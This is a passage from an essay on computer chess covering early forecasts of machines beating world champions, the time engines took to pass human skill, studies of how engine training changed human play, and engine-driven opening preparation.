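In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Kaufman says he is pretty sure that the knight-odds network, with suitable settings, would win every even game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. One draw in 2,000 games would correspond to a gap of about 1,440 points, almost twice the gap usually found by subtracting ratings. But Berger's Crafty draws about one game in ten against engines that are at least as strong. Both figures could be right, because an engine that calculates against perfect replies will play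 into a quiet, drawish position against anyone, while one that plays for mistakes keeps the game complicated until its opponent makes one.

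## What was forecast, and how long engines took to pass people

Forecasts of when a computer would beat the world chess champion date from 1957, forty years before Deep Blue did it. Researchers' early forecasts were decades too optimistic, and several leading players thought it would never happen. The forecasts that extended a measured trend in ratings were off by five years or less.

### The forecasts of 1957 and 1968

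Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, made the best-known forecast in an address in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. In the published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

Simon and Newell based their forecast on a handful of programs, without a measured rate of progress. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage that lists them. One program had learned to tell two written characters apart, another found proofs of mathematical theorems, a third played fair checkers, and several handled "the rudiments of chess". Simon and Newell warned that there were still very few examples, but they believed that these programs had begun to solve problems by rules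 of thumb, as people do, and that research was moving fast.

When the ten years ran out, the best chess program had only just reached the standard of an average tournament player. Deep Blue won its match 30 years after the deadline. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four. But in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That description is generous given the size of the error, but he was right that a computer could beat the best human player, which experts continued to dispute for decades. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a panel at a 1984 computing conference that could not agree whether one ever would.

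The second famous forecast had an easier target. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how David Levy, then Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor of artificial intelligence, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it would not, and their host, Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's stake.

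Levy won the bet in Toronto in August 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that until 1977 no program had been good enough to justify a formal match. In *The intelligent gamer* (Levy, 1984), he rated Chess 4.7 at about 1850, or 350 points below master level. Programs did not reliably beat international masters like Levy until Deep Thought, at the end of the 1980s, so McCarthy and Michie were about ten years too early.

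### Players, programmers and the trend line

Players tended to base their forecasts on what machines lacked. Winter's *Chess and Computers* collects many of these forecasts. On Moscow television in 1963, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh expected machines to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years; they did so ten years sooner. The former world champion Vasily Smyslov compared chess to music and thought a machine could never play chess better than a person. Also in 1963, the American writers Horowitz and Rothenberg expected people to keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a fantastically fast computer. Bobby Fischer wrote in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, since that could not be as hard as putting a man on the Moon.

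In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence also meant intuition and imagination. He asked the interviewer to imagine a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview.

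Programmers could base forecasts on ratings. According to Levy, the best programs were rated just above 1600 in 1974, about 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in September 1983. They gained about 65 points a year, and at that pace they would have reached Fischer's level in 1992. In 1986, Levy made a similar extrapolation from results between 1967 and 1985, which had programs reaching the world champion's level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet discussion, reports this forecast and cites a later book by Levy and Newborn.

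Levy did not trust his own line, and three years later he guessed 2014. He was one of 43 computer scientists and strong players who gave estimates at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton. Their median estimate was about 2000, and the mean, excluding answers of "never", was 2005. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team said 1994, Kaufman said 1995, and Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz and later Crafty, said 2000.

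By 1993 Hyatt had moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on the problem of the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way but no friendly pawns beside it for support. Such a pawn can win the game or be lost, and Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. He expected Deep Blue's general rules to be enough to beat masters, but not Kasparov. The problem was real, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later without a complete solution to it. A program can misjudge some positions and still win if it makes fewer mistakes in others.

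In 1990 Hsu and colleagues made the most precise forecast. They planned to raise Deep Thought's speed from 750,000 positions a second to a billion, which they expected would let it search about four plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, the new machine would gain 800 points and reach 3400, 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. Kasparov conceded that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

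Deep Blue beat Kasparov five years later than forecast, with a fifth of the planned speed, which reduced its search depth by about one ply. The same rule would have put its rating at about 3200. A player of that strength should score about 5½ points in six games against Kasparov, but Deep Blue scored 3½. Six games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the rule overestimated how much extra speed improved play at that level.

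McCarthy, who had lost the bet with Levy, made a more accurate forecast in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989). He thought that known techniques and faster hardware, probably special chess hardware, would make it possible to defeat the world champion within ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicted that this would happen by the end of the 1990s, at a time when he put the leading program at 2400 and the champion at 2800. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer would be champion within four years.

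| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is champion | 1957 | By 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy and Michie: a program beats Levy | 1968 | By 1978 | Late 1980s | About 10 years too early |
| Levy's trend line: champion's level | 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Kasparov: no grandmaster loses before 2000 | 1988 | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
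| McCarthy: programs can beat the champion | 1989 | By 1999 | 1997 | Correct |
| Edmonton median: the champion loses | 1989 | About 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues: their machine beats Kasparov | 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Hyatt: the champion loses | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13–23 years too late |

The table uses the 1997 match as the date a computer became champion, which makes the optimistic forecasts look more accurate. *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) compared past guesses with two trend lines, one based on search speed and one on yearly gains in strength. It concluded only that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. If the test were a machine clearly stronger than any person, the right date would be nearer 2005, and the Edmonton mean would be almost exactly right.

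### The view that people would keep pace

After 1997 the trend seemed to stall. In October 2003, Sonas argued in *Man vs Machine* that computers would not inevitably overtake the best players. He had collected the slower games between leading programs and people rated 2700 or more, and found that the last seven matches and tournaments had all ended level. Programs on the Swedish (SSDF) list had just passed 2800, a rating only Kasparov and Kramnik had reached, but Sonas did not believe the list's scale matched the one used for people.

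He gave his reasons a month later in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003). The leading programs were gaining about 70 points a year on the Swedish list, of which he attributed 40 to hardware and 30 to software. But those gains were against other programs. An engine that searches 17 plies searches everything a 15-ply engine does and more, so it wins heavily. A person doesn't look that far ahead against either engine, so the extra depth should matter less. Results against people seemed to support this. The programs' performance rating rose by about 200 points between 1995–97 and 1998–2000 but by only 62 in the next three years, and Sonas found no gain against people rated above 2550.

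Before Kramnik's defeat in Bonn, the programmer Jeff Atwood wrote in *Chess*, a post on his blog Coding Horror, that faster hardware and better algorithms were unlikely to bring further meaningful gains.

The grandmasters lost in Bilbao a year after Sonas's first article, and Kramnik lost two years later. One weakness of Sonas's argument was the small number of games. If two players meet 40 times and draw half the games, the result fixes the rating gap only to within nearly 80 points either way. Programs could have gained 20 points a year on the top players for several years without the results clearly showing it. The favourable terms of Kramnik's 2002 match also helped keep the scores level. Sonas was right, though, that a rating point gained against other engines may be worth less against people.

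### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of progress in AI, has made the most direct attempt to measure how long engines took to pass people. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from beginner to superhuman level. The end date comes from the Swedish list, where Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 in 2006. That was above Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating up to then.

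AI Impacts acknowledges that the start date is poorly supported. It comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the group could not find the figures behind it. Moravec's *Robot* (1998) shows ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to more than 2700 in 1997. Another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, before anyone had published a program that could play a full game. Programs plausibly played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, but nobody measured this.

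The end date is uncertain for a different reason. Rybka's rating was only 51 points above Kasparov's record, and the testers had lowered their whole list by about twice that much in 2000. They based that correction on only about 100 games, against people whose average rating was below 2400. If the list was still 100 points too high in 2006, Rybka was actually 49 points below the record. At a gain of 70 points a year, engines would have closed that gap in less than a year. Kramnik's defeat in December 2006 also supports an end date close to this one.

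The length of the crossing depends much more on the choice of milestones than on errors in the ratings. In another study, AI Impacts treats 1997 as the year chess programs became superhuman, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years. Programs took 23 years to get from their first master's rating, in 1983, to Rybka's 2902. The usual figure of about two decades is the time programs took to pass through grandmaster level, from their first tournament win over a grandmaster to the last serious contest.

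| Milestone | Date | Years since Larsen's defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought beats Larsen in a tournament | November 1988 | 0 |
| The world champion loses a classical game | February 1996 | 7 |
| The world champion loses a match | May 1997 | 8½ |
| A team of strong grandmasters loses clearly | October 2004 | 16 |
| A person beats a top engine for the last time | November 2005 | 17 |
| The world champion loses the last major match | December 2006 | 18 |
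| People have no chance, in Kramnik's view | About 2010 | About 21 |

This starting point depends on the time limit. A program from Northwestern University had already beaten the grandmaster Robert Hübner at blitz in 1977. Kramnik's defeat came 29 years after that game.

### Why a steady rise looked sudden

AI Impacts' second study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, used the highest rating on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. These ratings rose roughly in a straight line. AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of progress it equals at the earlier rate. No jump equalled ten years or more, and the largest, in 2008, equalled about four.

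Part of that jump came from the Swedish testers' switch to much faster computers in 2008, just as Deep Rybka 3 overtook the previous leader. CCRL and CEGT had not changed their hardware, and their lists also showed a large jump, so Rybka had clearly improved. But the Swedish jump was about 120 points larger, roughly what the average program on the Swedish list gained from the new machines. The study ends before Stockfish adopted its neural network in 2020. That change immediately added at least 80 points, or about two years of progress at the Swedish list's rate since 2006.

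A steady rise in rating can produce a sudden change in match results. Suppose an engine gains 50 points a year on a champion whose strength stays constant, and the two draw half their games. Two years before the engine catches up, it is 100 points behind and has about a 9% chance of winning a six-game match. Two years after, it is 100 points ahead and has about a 77% chance. For decades before that, anyone who watched only for the champion's defeat would have seen no change, because a program rated 1600 and one rated 2200 both lose to the champion nearly every time.

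More than six years passed between Kasparov's games against Deep Thought and his first match with Deep Blue. Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster who commentated on the 1997 match, had expected Kasparov to win it easily and was stunned when he lost. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Seirawan nevertheless calls the defeat inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007.

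### Other games

Programs beat world champions in other games before they did in chess. Levy describes a backgammon program that beat the champion Luigi Villa 7–1 in 1979, with some luck in the dice rolls, and an Othello program that won a game against the Othello world champion in 1981. AI Impacts has estimated how long programs took to cross the range of human skill in several games.

| Game | From | To | Time taken |
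|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |

The chess row repeats the estimate above. The Go row comes from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), the draughts row from an AI Impacts summary (2020), and the StarCraft row from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The times are not strictly comparable. The StarCraft estimate stops at professional level, and the early Go ratings are informed guesses, because Go programs seldom played in human tournaments.

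Programs took decades to pass people in all four games, but their progress was not equally steady. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind revealed a new version that won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie had faced. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points, which chess engines gaining 50 points a year would have needed about seven years to achieve. Matches between related programs can exaggerate a difference in strength, but few chess engines have improved so much in one step.

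### How far the pattern applies elsewhere

The chess record gives forecasters two reasons for confidence. Progress was measurable and steady, so a trend line drawn in 1986 came within three years of the right date. Engines also kept improving after they passed human level. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year. Developers improved engines by testing them against other engines, so there was no particular reason for progress to pause at the best human rating. A program that learned only by copying grandmasters might have slowed down near their level.

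Both advantages depend on features that many other fields lack. Chess has exact rules, and every game has a clear result and costs almost nothing to run, so developers can play 20,000 games to detect a tiny improvement. No one can test two sick-leave policies against each other thousands of times overnight. In their 1957 address, Simon and Newell separated well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy or judging the quality of a school system. They thought most of an executive's decisions were closer to the second kind.

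After Deep Blue's win, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata placed grandmaster chess near the top of the middle level on a three-level scale of difficulty. They noted that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday settings. The sociologist Fabian Anicker adds that a chess program can generate its own training data by playing itself. In *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), he still uses chess as a model for fields such as medicine and law, because his comparison is about what happens to human authority once machines are better, however long that takes.

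Chess engines are also narrow. In his 1989 argument, Kasparov assumed that a machine able to beat him would need the kind of intelligence required to write novels and conduct interviews. Deep Blue beat him without being able to do either. Language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece, can write novels and conduct interviews, but in 2026 most of them still played chess like beginners or casual players.

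In July 2026 the highest-rated general model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a chess rating of 1149, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1119. These figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis generated with the language model Claude from the results of a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark has its own rating pool, so its ratings are not exactly comparable with human ratings, and later models may do better. But engines are rated about 2,500 points higher, and a difference in rating scales can't explain a gap that large. Decades of progress in chess engines did not give general models the same skill, though a model with access to Stockfish could pass on its moves.

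Many of the models' failures are illegal moves. The benchmark calculates a legality score by multiplying the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games included an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating but a legality score of only 0.810, so at most 19% of its games included one.

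The analysis attributes these failures to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is an experiment in which giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This only partly supports the explanation, because more than a quarter of the model's moves were still illegal even though choosing from the list doesn't require tracking the board.

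## How training with engines changed the quality of human play

Once engines were stronger than any person, players could train against them and use them to find mistakes in their own games. Researchers also used engines to grade human moves. By this standard, the best players of the 2010s chose better moves than those of the 1980s. The engines' contribution to this improvement is harder to isolate, because game databases and the internet arrived in the same decades and more people played chess.

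### How an engine grades a move

An engine grades a move by evaluating the position after that move and after its own preferred move. The difference, in centipawns, is the loss. A player's average centipawn loss is the mean of these losses, and the match rate is the share of moves on which the player chose the engine's preferred move. The table gives an invented example of five moves by White, with values in centipawns from White's side. White played the engine's choice on moves 1 and 4.

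| Move | Value of the engine's choice | Value of the move played | Loss | Drop in winning chances (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +30 | +10 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 3 | +10 | −50 | 60 | 5.5 |
| 4 | −40 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +900 | +700 | 200 | 3.6 |

The average loss is 56 centipawns and the match rate is 40%. Most of the loss comes from the fifth move, which hardly matters because Black has just blundered a queen and White wins easily whether the advantage is seven pawns or nine. The last column uses Lichess's formula for converting an evaluation into winning chances. On that scale, the smaller slip in a level position reduces winning chances more than the fifth move does. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) therefore relies mainly on a measure called accuracy, which turns lost winning chances into a score out of 100.

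All these measures share a weakness. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* notes that the engine's evaluations assume the opponent will always find the best reply. A player who sets a trap that most people would fall into may therefore score worse, even if the trap works.

Simple averages also ignore how much the choice of move mattered. Even a weak player will often find a move that is far better than the rest, and missing the engine's choice means little when five moves are almost equal. Regan's intrinsic ratings, which investigators also use to detect cheating, take the alternatives into account. The model gives every legal move a probability that depends on how far its value falls below the best move's. It describes a player by two numbers, which measure sensitivity to small differences in value and consistency in avoiding large mistakes. Regan finds the pair that best fits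 the player's actual moves, then looks up the Elo rating at which players typically have such numbers. The method needs many moves to be precise, which is why its estimate for Pocket Fritz had such a wide margin of error.

### Making different eras comparable

A generation that exchanged queens early and agreed quick draws would have a low average loss simply because its positions were easy. Won positions can have the opposite effect and raise the average loss. In Koppe (2017), *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?*, the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot points out that many players who are sure of winning choose the simplest move over the best one. Researchers therefore leave out decided positions or measure winning chances instead.

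Memorised openings are harder to remove. Bilalić and colleagues drop the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60. But top players today often memorise openings well past move ten, and they have usually checked those moves with an engine.

Suppose a player loses 20 centipawns on each move worked out at the board and none on memorised moves. If the player has memorised the first ten moves of a 40-move game, a measure that leaves out those ten gives an average loss of 20. If the player memorises the first 20 instead, the same measure includes ten memorised moves among the remaining 30. The average loss then falls by a third, to about 13, even though the player is no better at working out moves. Longer memorised openings probably account for some of the measured rise in accuracy.

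### More than a century of tournament games

Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners graded more than 24,000 games with a single engine in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (2020). The games date from 1890 to 2014 and contain over 1.6 million moves by world champions and their opponents, according to LMU's university news article *Better than our predecessors* (2020). Performance rose with age until about 35 and then levelled off. Players born later chose the best move more often than earlier players had at the same age.

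Much of this rise came before anyone could train with a strong engine. Performance "increased steadily over the course of the twentieth century", according to the researchers, as quoted in Nautilus. Medical Xpress (2020) adds that it rose sharply in the 1990s, when players gained access to computer opponents, and that modern professionals play many more games than their predecessors.

Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the shift towards younger ages to differences between generations rather than to particular years. A difference between generations suggests that people benefited from how they learned chess when they were young, whereas a new tool that helped everyone equally as soon as it appeared would have improved players of all ages together. But a player's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so statistics cannot fully separate the effects of age, year and birth year without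 further assumptions. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* describes the same problem in rating data. Sunde also notes that players who decline tend to stop competing, which makes older players look better than they would if everyone kept playing.

Alliot compared the world champions with each other directly, using Stockfish to evaluate more than two million positions from 26,000 games played by all the champions since Wilhelm Steinitz in the late nineteenth century. From each champion's errors, he estimated how likely that player was to go wrong in a given situation, and then simulated matches between them. For champions who had played each other, the simulations predicted the results better than Elo ratings did. Carlsen came out ahead of all nineteen others. But Fischer, who gave up the title in 1975, came third, ahead of Anand, so being born later and having modern engines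 do not guarantee better moves.

### The best players since 1985

The largest study of elite players covers 11.6 million moves. For every year from 1985 to 2021, Bilalić and colleagues selected the 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 aged under 20 and the top 20 aged over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade all of these players' classical games, including the opponents' moves.

The top 20 improved steadily from the mid-1990s until the early 2010s. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best engine on sale, but any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. The researchers therefore used a statistical method to look for sudden breaks in the trends. The juniors had one in about 1999, when personal computers could run engines of grandmaster strength and the internet was spreading. The accuracy of the top 20 had no break. The seniors had one in the mid-2010s,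 but their early figures rest on so few games that better data may explain the break.

Neural-network engines made no visible difference to the accuracy of the top 20 players. Their accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits and online play during the pandemic may be the reasons. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020, but by these measures he had played slightly better in 2012 and 2013.

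An earlier conference abstract, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), used 2.8 million moves and reported two periods of substantial improvement. It attributed the first, among young players in the late 1990s, to computers and the internet, and the second, among adults in the late 2010s, to neural-network engines. The results above, based on four times as many moves, support only the first.

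Several other explanations fit the steady rise. A larger chess population produces a stronger top 20 even if no individual learns any faster, and comparing each year's top 20 cannot rule this out. Players also gained access to databases and the internet at about the same time as strong engines. Children who start earlier and play more would improve even without engines. Bilalić and colleagues call their evidence for the effect of engines in the 1990s largely circumstantial.

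Another objection is that measuring accuracy with an engine favours players who copy engines. A player who has learned which moves Stockfish tends to choose will match it more often, even where another move is just as good. This bias should have been strongest after 2018, when players could study with engines much like the one used to grade their games. But accuracy did not rise in those years, so copying is unlikely to explain much of the earlier improvement, unless faster games and the pandemic hid its effect.

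### Countries with and without chess computers

A natural experiment during the Cold War gives better evidence of cause and effect. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in 1977, and by 1987 more than a million West Germans had access to one. Soviet players had almost none until 1989, because no Soviet factory made a competitive model and a Western embargo kept microchips out. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to compare about 20,000 players from the two regions over 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

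Gaessler and Piezunka follow each player over time, so the result cannot come from better newcomers joining a growing chess population. Players in the two regions developed in parallel before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989. The researchers estimate that access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 points, enough to score 1.6 more points in 100 games against a formerly equal opponent.

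That is a small gain, but there are two reasons to think it understates the benefit of training with a machine. The estimate averages over everyone in a region where chess computers were on sale, including people who never used one. And if all Western players had improved equally, games among themselves would not have changed their ratings, so only games against Soviet players could have shown the improvement.

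Other details suggest that the computers caused the improvement. Players improved mainly when the best machine on sale was stronger than they were. Those in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find, improved more. Early machines always opened the same way with White, so people usually took White when training against them. Their tournament play with White seems to have improved more than their play with Black, but both this difference and the overall fall in average centipawn loss could be due to chance. The evidence from after 1989 is also weaker than the earlier evidence, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and much else was changing for its players.

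Players with access to chess computers were less likely than players without them to turn an opponent's serious mistake into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that this is because machines seldom blunder through tiredness or inattention, so people who train against them get little practice at spotting such mistakes.

### Why top ratings hardly rose

Kasparov was rated 2720 in 1985 and reached 2851 in 1999. Carlsen's record of 2882 is only 31 points higher, and his current rating of 2804 is below Kasparov's best. Yet the top 20 players were still becoming more accurate after 1999.

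Ratings measure only differences between players, so they do not show an improvement that everyone shares. All the leading players have access to engines, so they share much of the benefit.

Ratings across the whole list can also drift, and changes in who enters it push them both up and down. FIDE lowered the minimum rating for its list from 2200 to 1500 over the years, which brought in many young players who improve faster than their ratings. If a junior rated 1800 already plays as well as an adult rated 2000, the adult's expected score is 0.76 a game, but the adult will average only 0.5. With K = 20, the adult loses about 5 rating points a game without playing any worse. The junior, with K = 40, gains about 10, so each game adds about 5 points to the pool while lowering the established player's rating.

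In 2011, Regan and Guy Haworth compared the moves of equally rated players from the 1970s, 1990s and 2000s. They found that the quality of play at a given rating had stayed nearly constant, which suggests little rating inflation over that period.

If so, the slow growth in top ratings is less puzzling, because the moves improved only a little too. Between 1995 and 2010, the top 20 raised their match rate by only about two percentage points, or one extra match in every 50 moves. Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of over eight points in the same period, but they studied only the champions and their opponents. Either gain is small next to the progress engines made in those years.

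### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

New engines helped Go players more visibly than chess players. Bilalić and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players' moves improved within a year of the release of a free neural-network engine in 2017. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such engines, showed no significant improvement. The games probably differed because the best Go programs had been far weaker than top professionals until then, while chess players had already spent a decade training with engines that could beat them.

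A stronger engine may still contain ideas that people have not learned from watching it play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's network and teach them to grandmasters.

On the way to its output, the network turns each position into a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of numbers, v, which gives a high total when multiplied with the activations of positions where the concept is present. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rated worse. They then looked for the simplest v, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfied

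v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. If the preferred line worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

This produced far too many candidate concepts, some of them familiar and others useful in only one position. The researchers therefore searched only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They next checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of the network that seldom found the right moves, training it on some examples and testing it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, they removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games. A concept that passes this mathematical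 test of novelty may still be familiar to a grandmaster.

In one surviving concept, White attacks a knight with a bishop, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached in one move. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster who saw this position moved the bishop directly to its final square.

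Four grandmasters took part in the study, all of whom had held a world championship title. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the ratings of three as between 2700 and 2800 and of the fourth as between 2600 and 2700. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

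| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, but a net gain of only 11 puzzles, spread across the concepts in this way, implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even so, luck alone would seldom produce such an improvement.

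It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the first set may just have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced would look for such moves anyway. They also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, even when another move was good. They call the study a proof of concept, and it did not test whether anyone remembered the ideas months later or scored better in tournaments.

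### Who gained most

In the Cold War comparison, chess computers most helped weaker players and those with few opponents nearby. Rating differences among people who played throughout the 1980s grew in both regions, but much less in the West than in the Soviet Union, as we would expect if computers helped weaker players catch up.

By the late 1990s, chess computers had become good enough to help even the strongest players. A talented child anywhere with a computer could now get practice and analysis that had once been available only near strong clubs and coaches. Carlsen, for example, comes from Norway, which had little chess tradition. Kramnik, who grew up in Russia, recalls having none of the resources that young players now use, such as practice opponents that never tire, large game collections and perfect endgame tables.

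Young players also began earning the grandmaster title sooner. Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that stood until Judit Polgár broke it in 1991. By 2002, Sergey Karjakin had lowered it to 12 years and 7 months. Abhimanyu Mishra later lowered it by just over two more months, a small change given how much stronger engines had become. Besides playing strength, the record depends on a child having enough qualifying tournaments to enter and someone to pay for the travel.

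## Opening preparation, draws and new formats

Players can't consult an engine during a game, but they can work out opening moves with one beforehand and play them from memory. Leading grandmasters often prepare the first 10 to 20 moves this way, according to TechSpot. If both players follow moves that engines rate as equal, they may agree to a draw after finding few moves of their own. Some players and commentators fear that such draws will kill classical chess.

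### The life of an opening idea

Before an important match, a player and a team of helpers, known as seconds, run engines day and night to find a move the opponent is unlikely to have studied. They check the plausible replies and choose an answer to each one, and the player memorises the results and waits for a chance to use them. The surprise seldom works twice, because broadcasts show an engine's evaluation beside the board. Anyone watching can see almost at once whether the new move is sound, and later opponents can prepare the best reply.

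In the third game of the 2008 title match, Anand played Black against Kramnik and gave up a pawn on move 14 to bring out a bishop. Kramnik had to work out his replies at the board, ran short of time and lost. Two games later, after several days to study the position, Kramnik allowed it again. Anand changed his next move and won again, and the line did not reappear in the match.

A few ideas last much longer. In his 2000 title match against Kasparov, Kramnik relied on the Berlin Defence, in which Black accepts an early exchange of queens and loses the right to castle (to move the king to safety behind a rook). In Kramnik's account, quoted in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), engines of the 1990s put White about a pawn ahead in the endgame, but he trusted his own judgement that Black's problems were manageable. Kasparov did not win a game in the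 match. Modern engines rate most of these positions as level, and AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin when it has Black.

By 2021, preparation could cover an entire game. Big Think reported that after one game of that year's world championship match, Ian Nepomniachtchi said he had studied every move beforehand.

Sonas (2011), in *What exactly is the problem of draws in chess?*, measured how long games follow known openings by finding the first move in each game that led to a position no master had reached before. This move typically came on White's seventh move in the 1880s, White's 11th in 2000 and Black's 11th in 2010. Among the top 20 players it came about two moves later. Known openings were lengthening by about one ply every ten years, no faster than in the 1960s and 1970s, so engines had not visibly sped up their growth. But the measure only detects where players leave published games,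 and a player may know many more moves from private analysis.

### Why players choose second-best moves

Opponents prepare with much the same engines, so the move they have studied most is usually the engine's first choice. A rarer move can be only slightly worse. As in the earlier example of graded moves, giving up 20 centipawns in a nearly level position lowers a player's winning chances by less than two percentage points. If the opponent then has to play without preparation and makes one mistake of the same size, the player has recovered the loss.

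TechSpot describes two games from the 2024 Candidates, the tournament that decides who challenges the world champion, in which a player chose a weaker, little-studied line. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, aged 18, answered a standard opening with a move that engines had long rated as flawed. Peter Leko, a former title challenger who was commentating, had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to work out the position alone and lost. Nakamura took the same approach in the other game but only drew.

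The chess journalist Peter Doggers told Bloomberg that players had given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and were "going for surprises". This changes how White uses the first-move advantage, which Stockfish evaluates at a little over a fifth of a pawn. A player who picks the third-best move gives up some of that edge to reach a position the opponent doesn't know. Black can do the same, but it is riskier because Black starts slightly worse.

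A player who memorises an engine's moves uncritically looks strong until the opponent leaves the prepared line, and may then not understand the position. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls this use of engines "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top choice.

### How often top players draw

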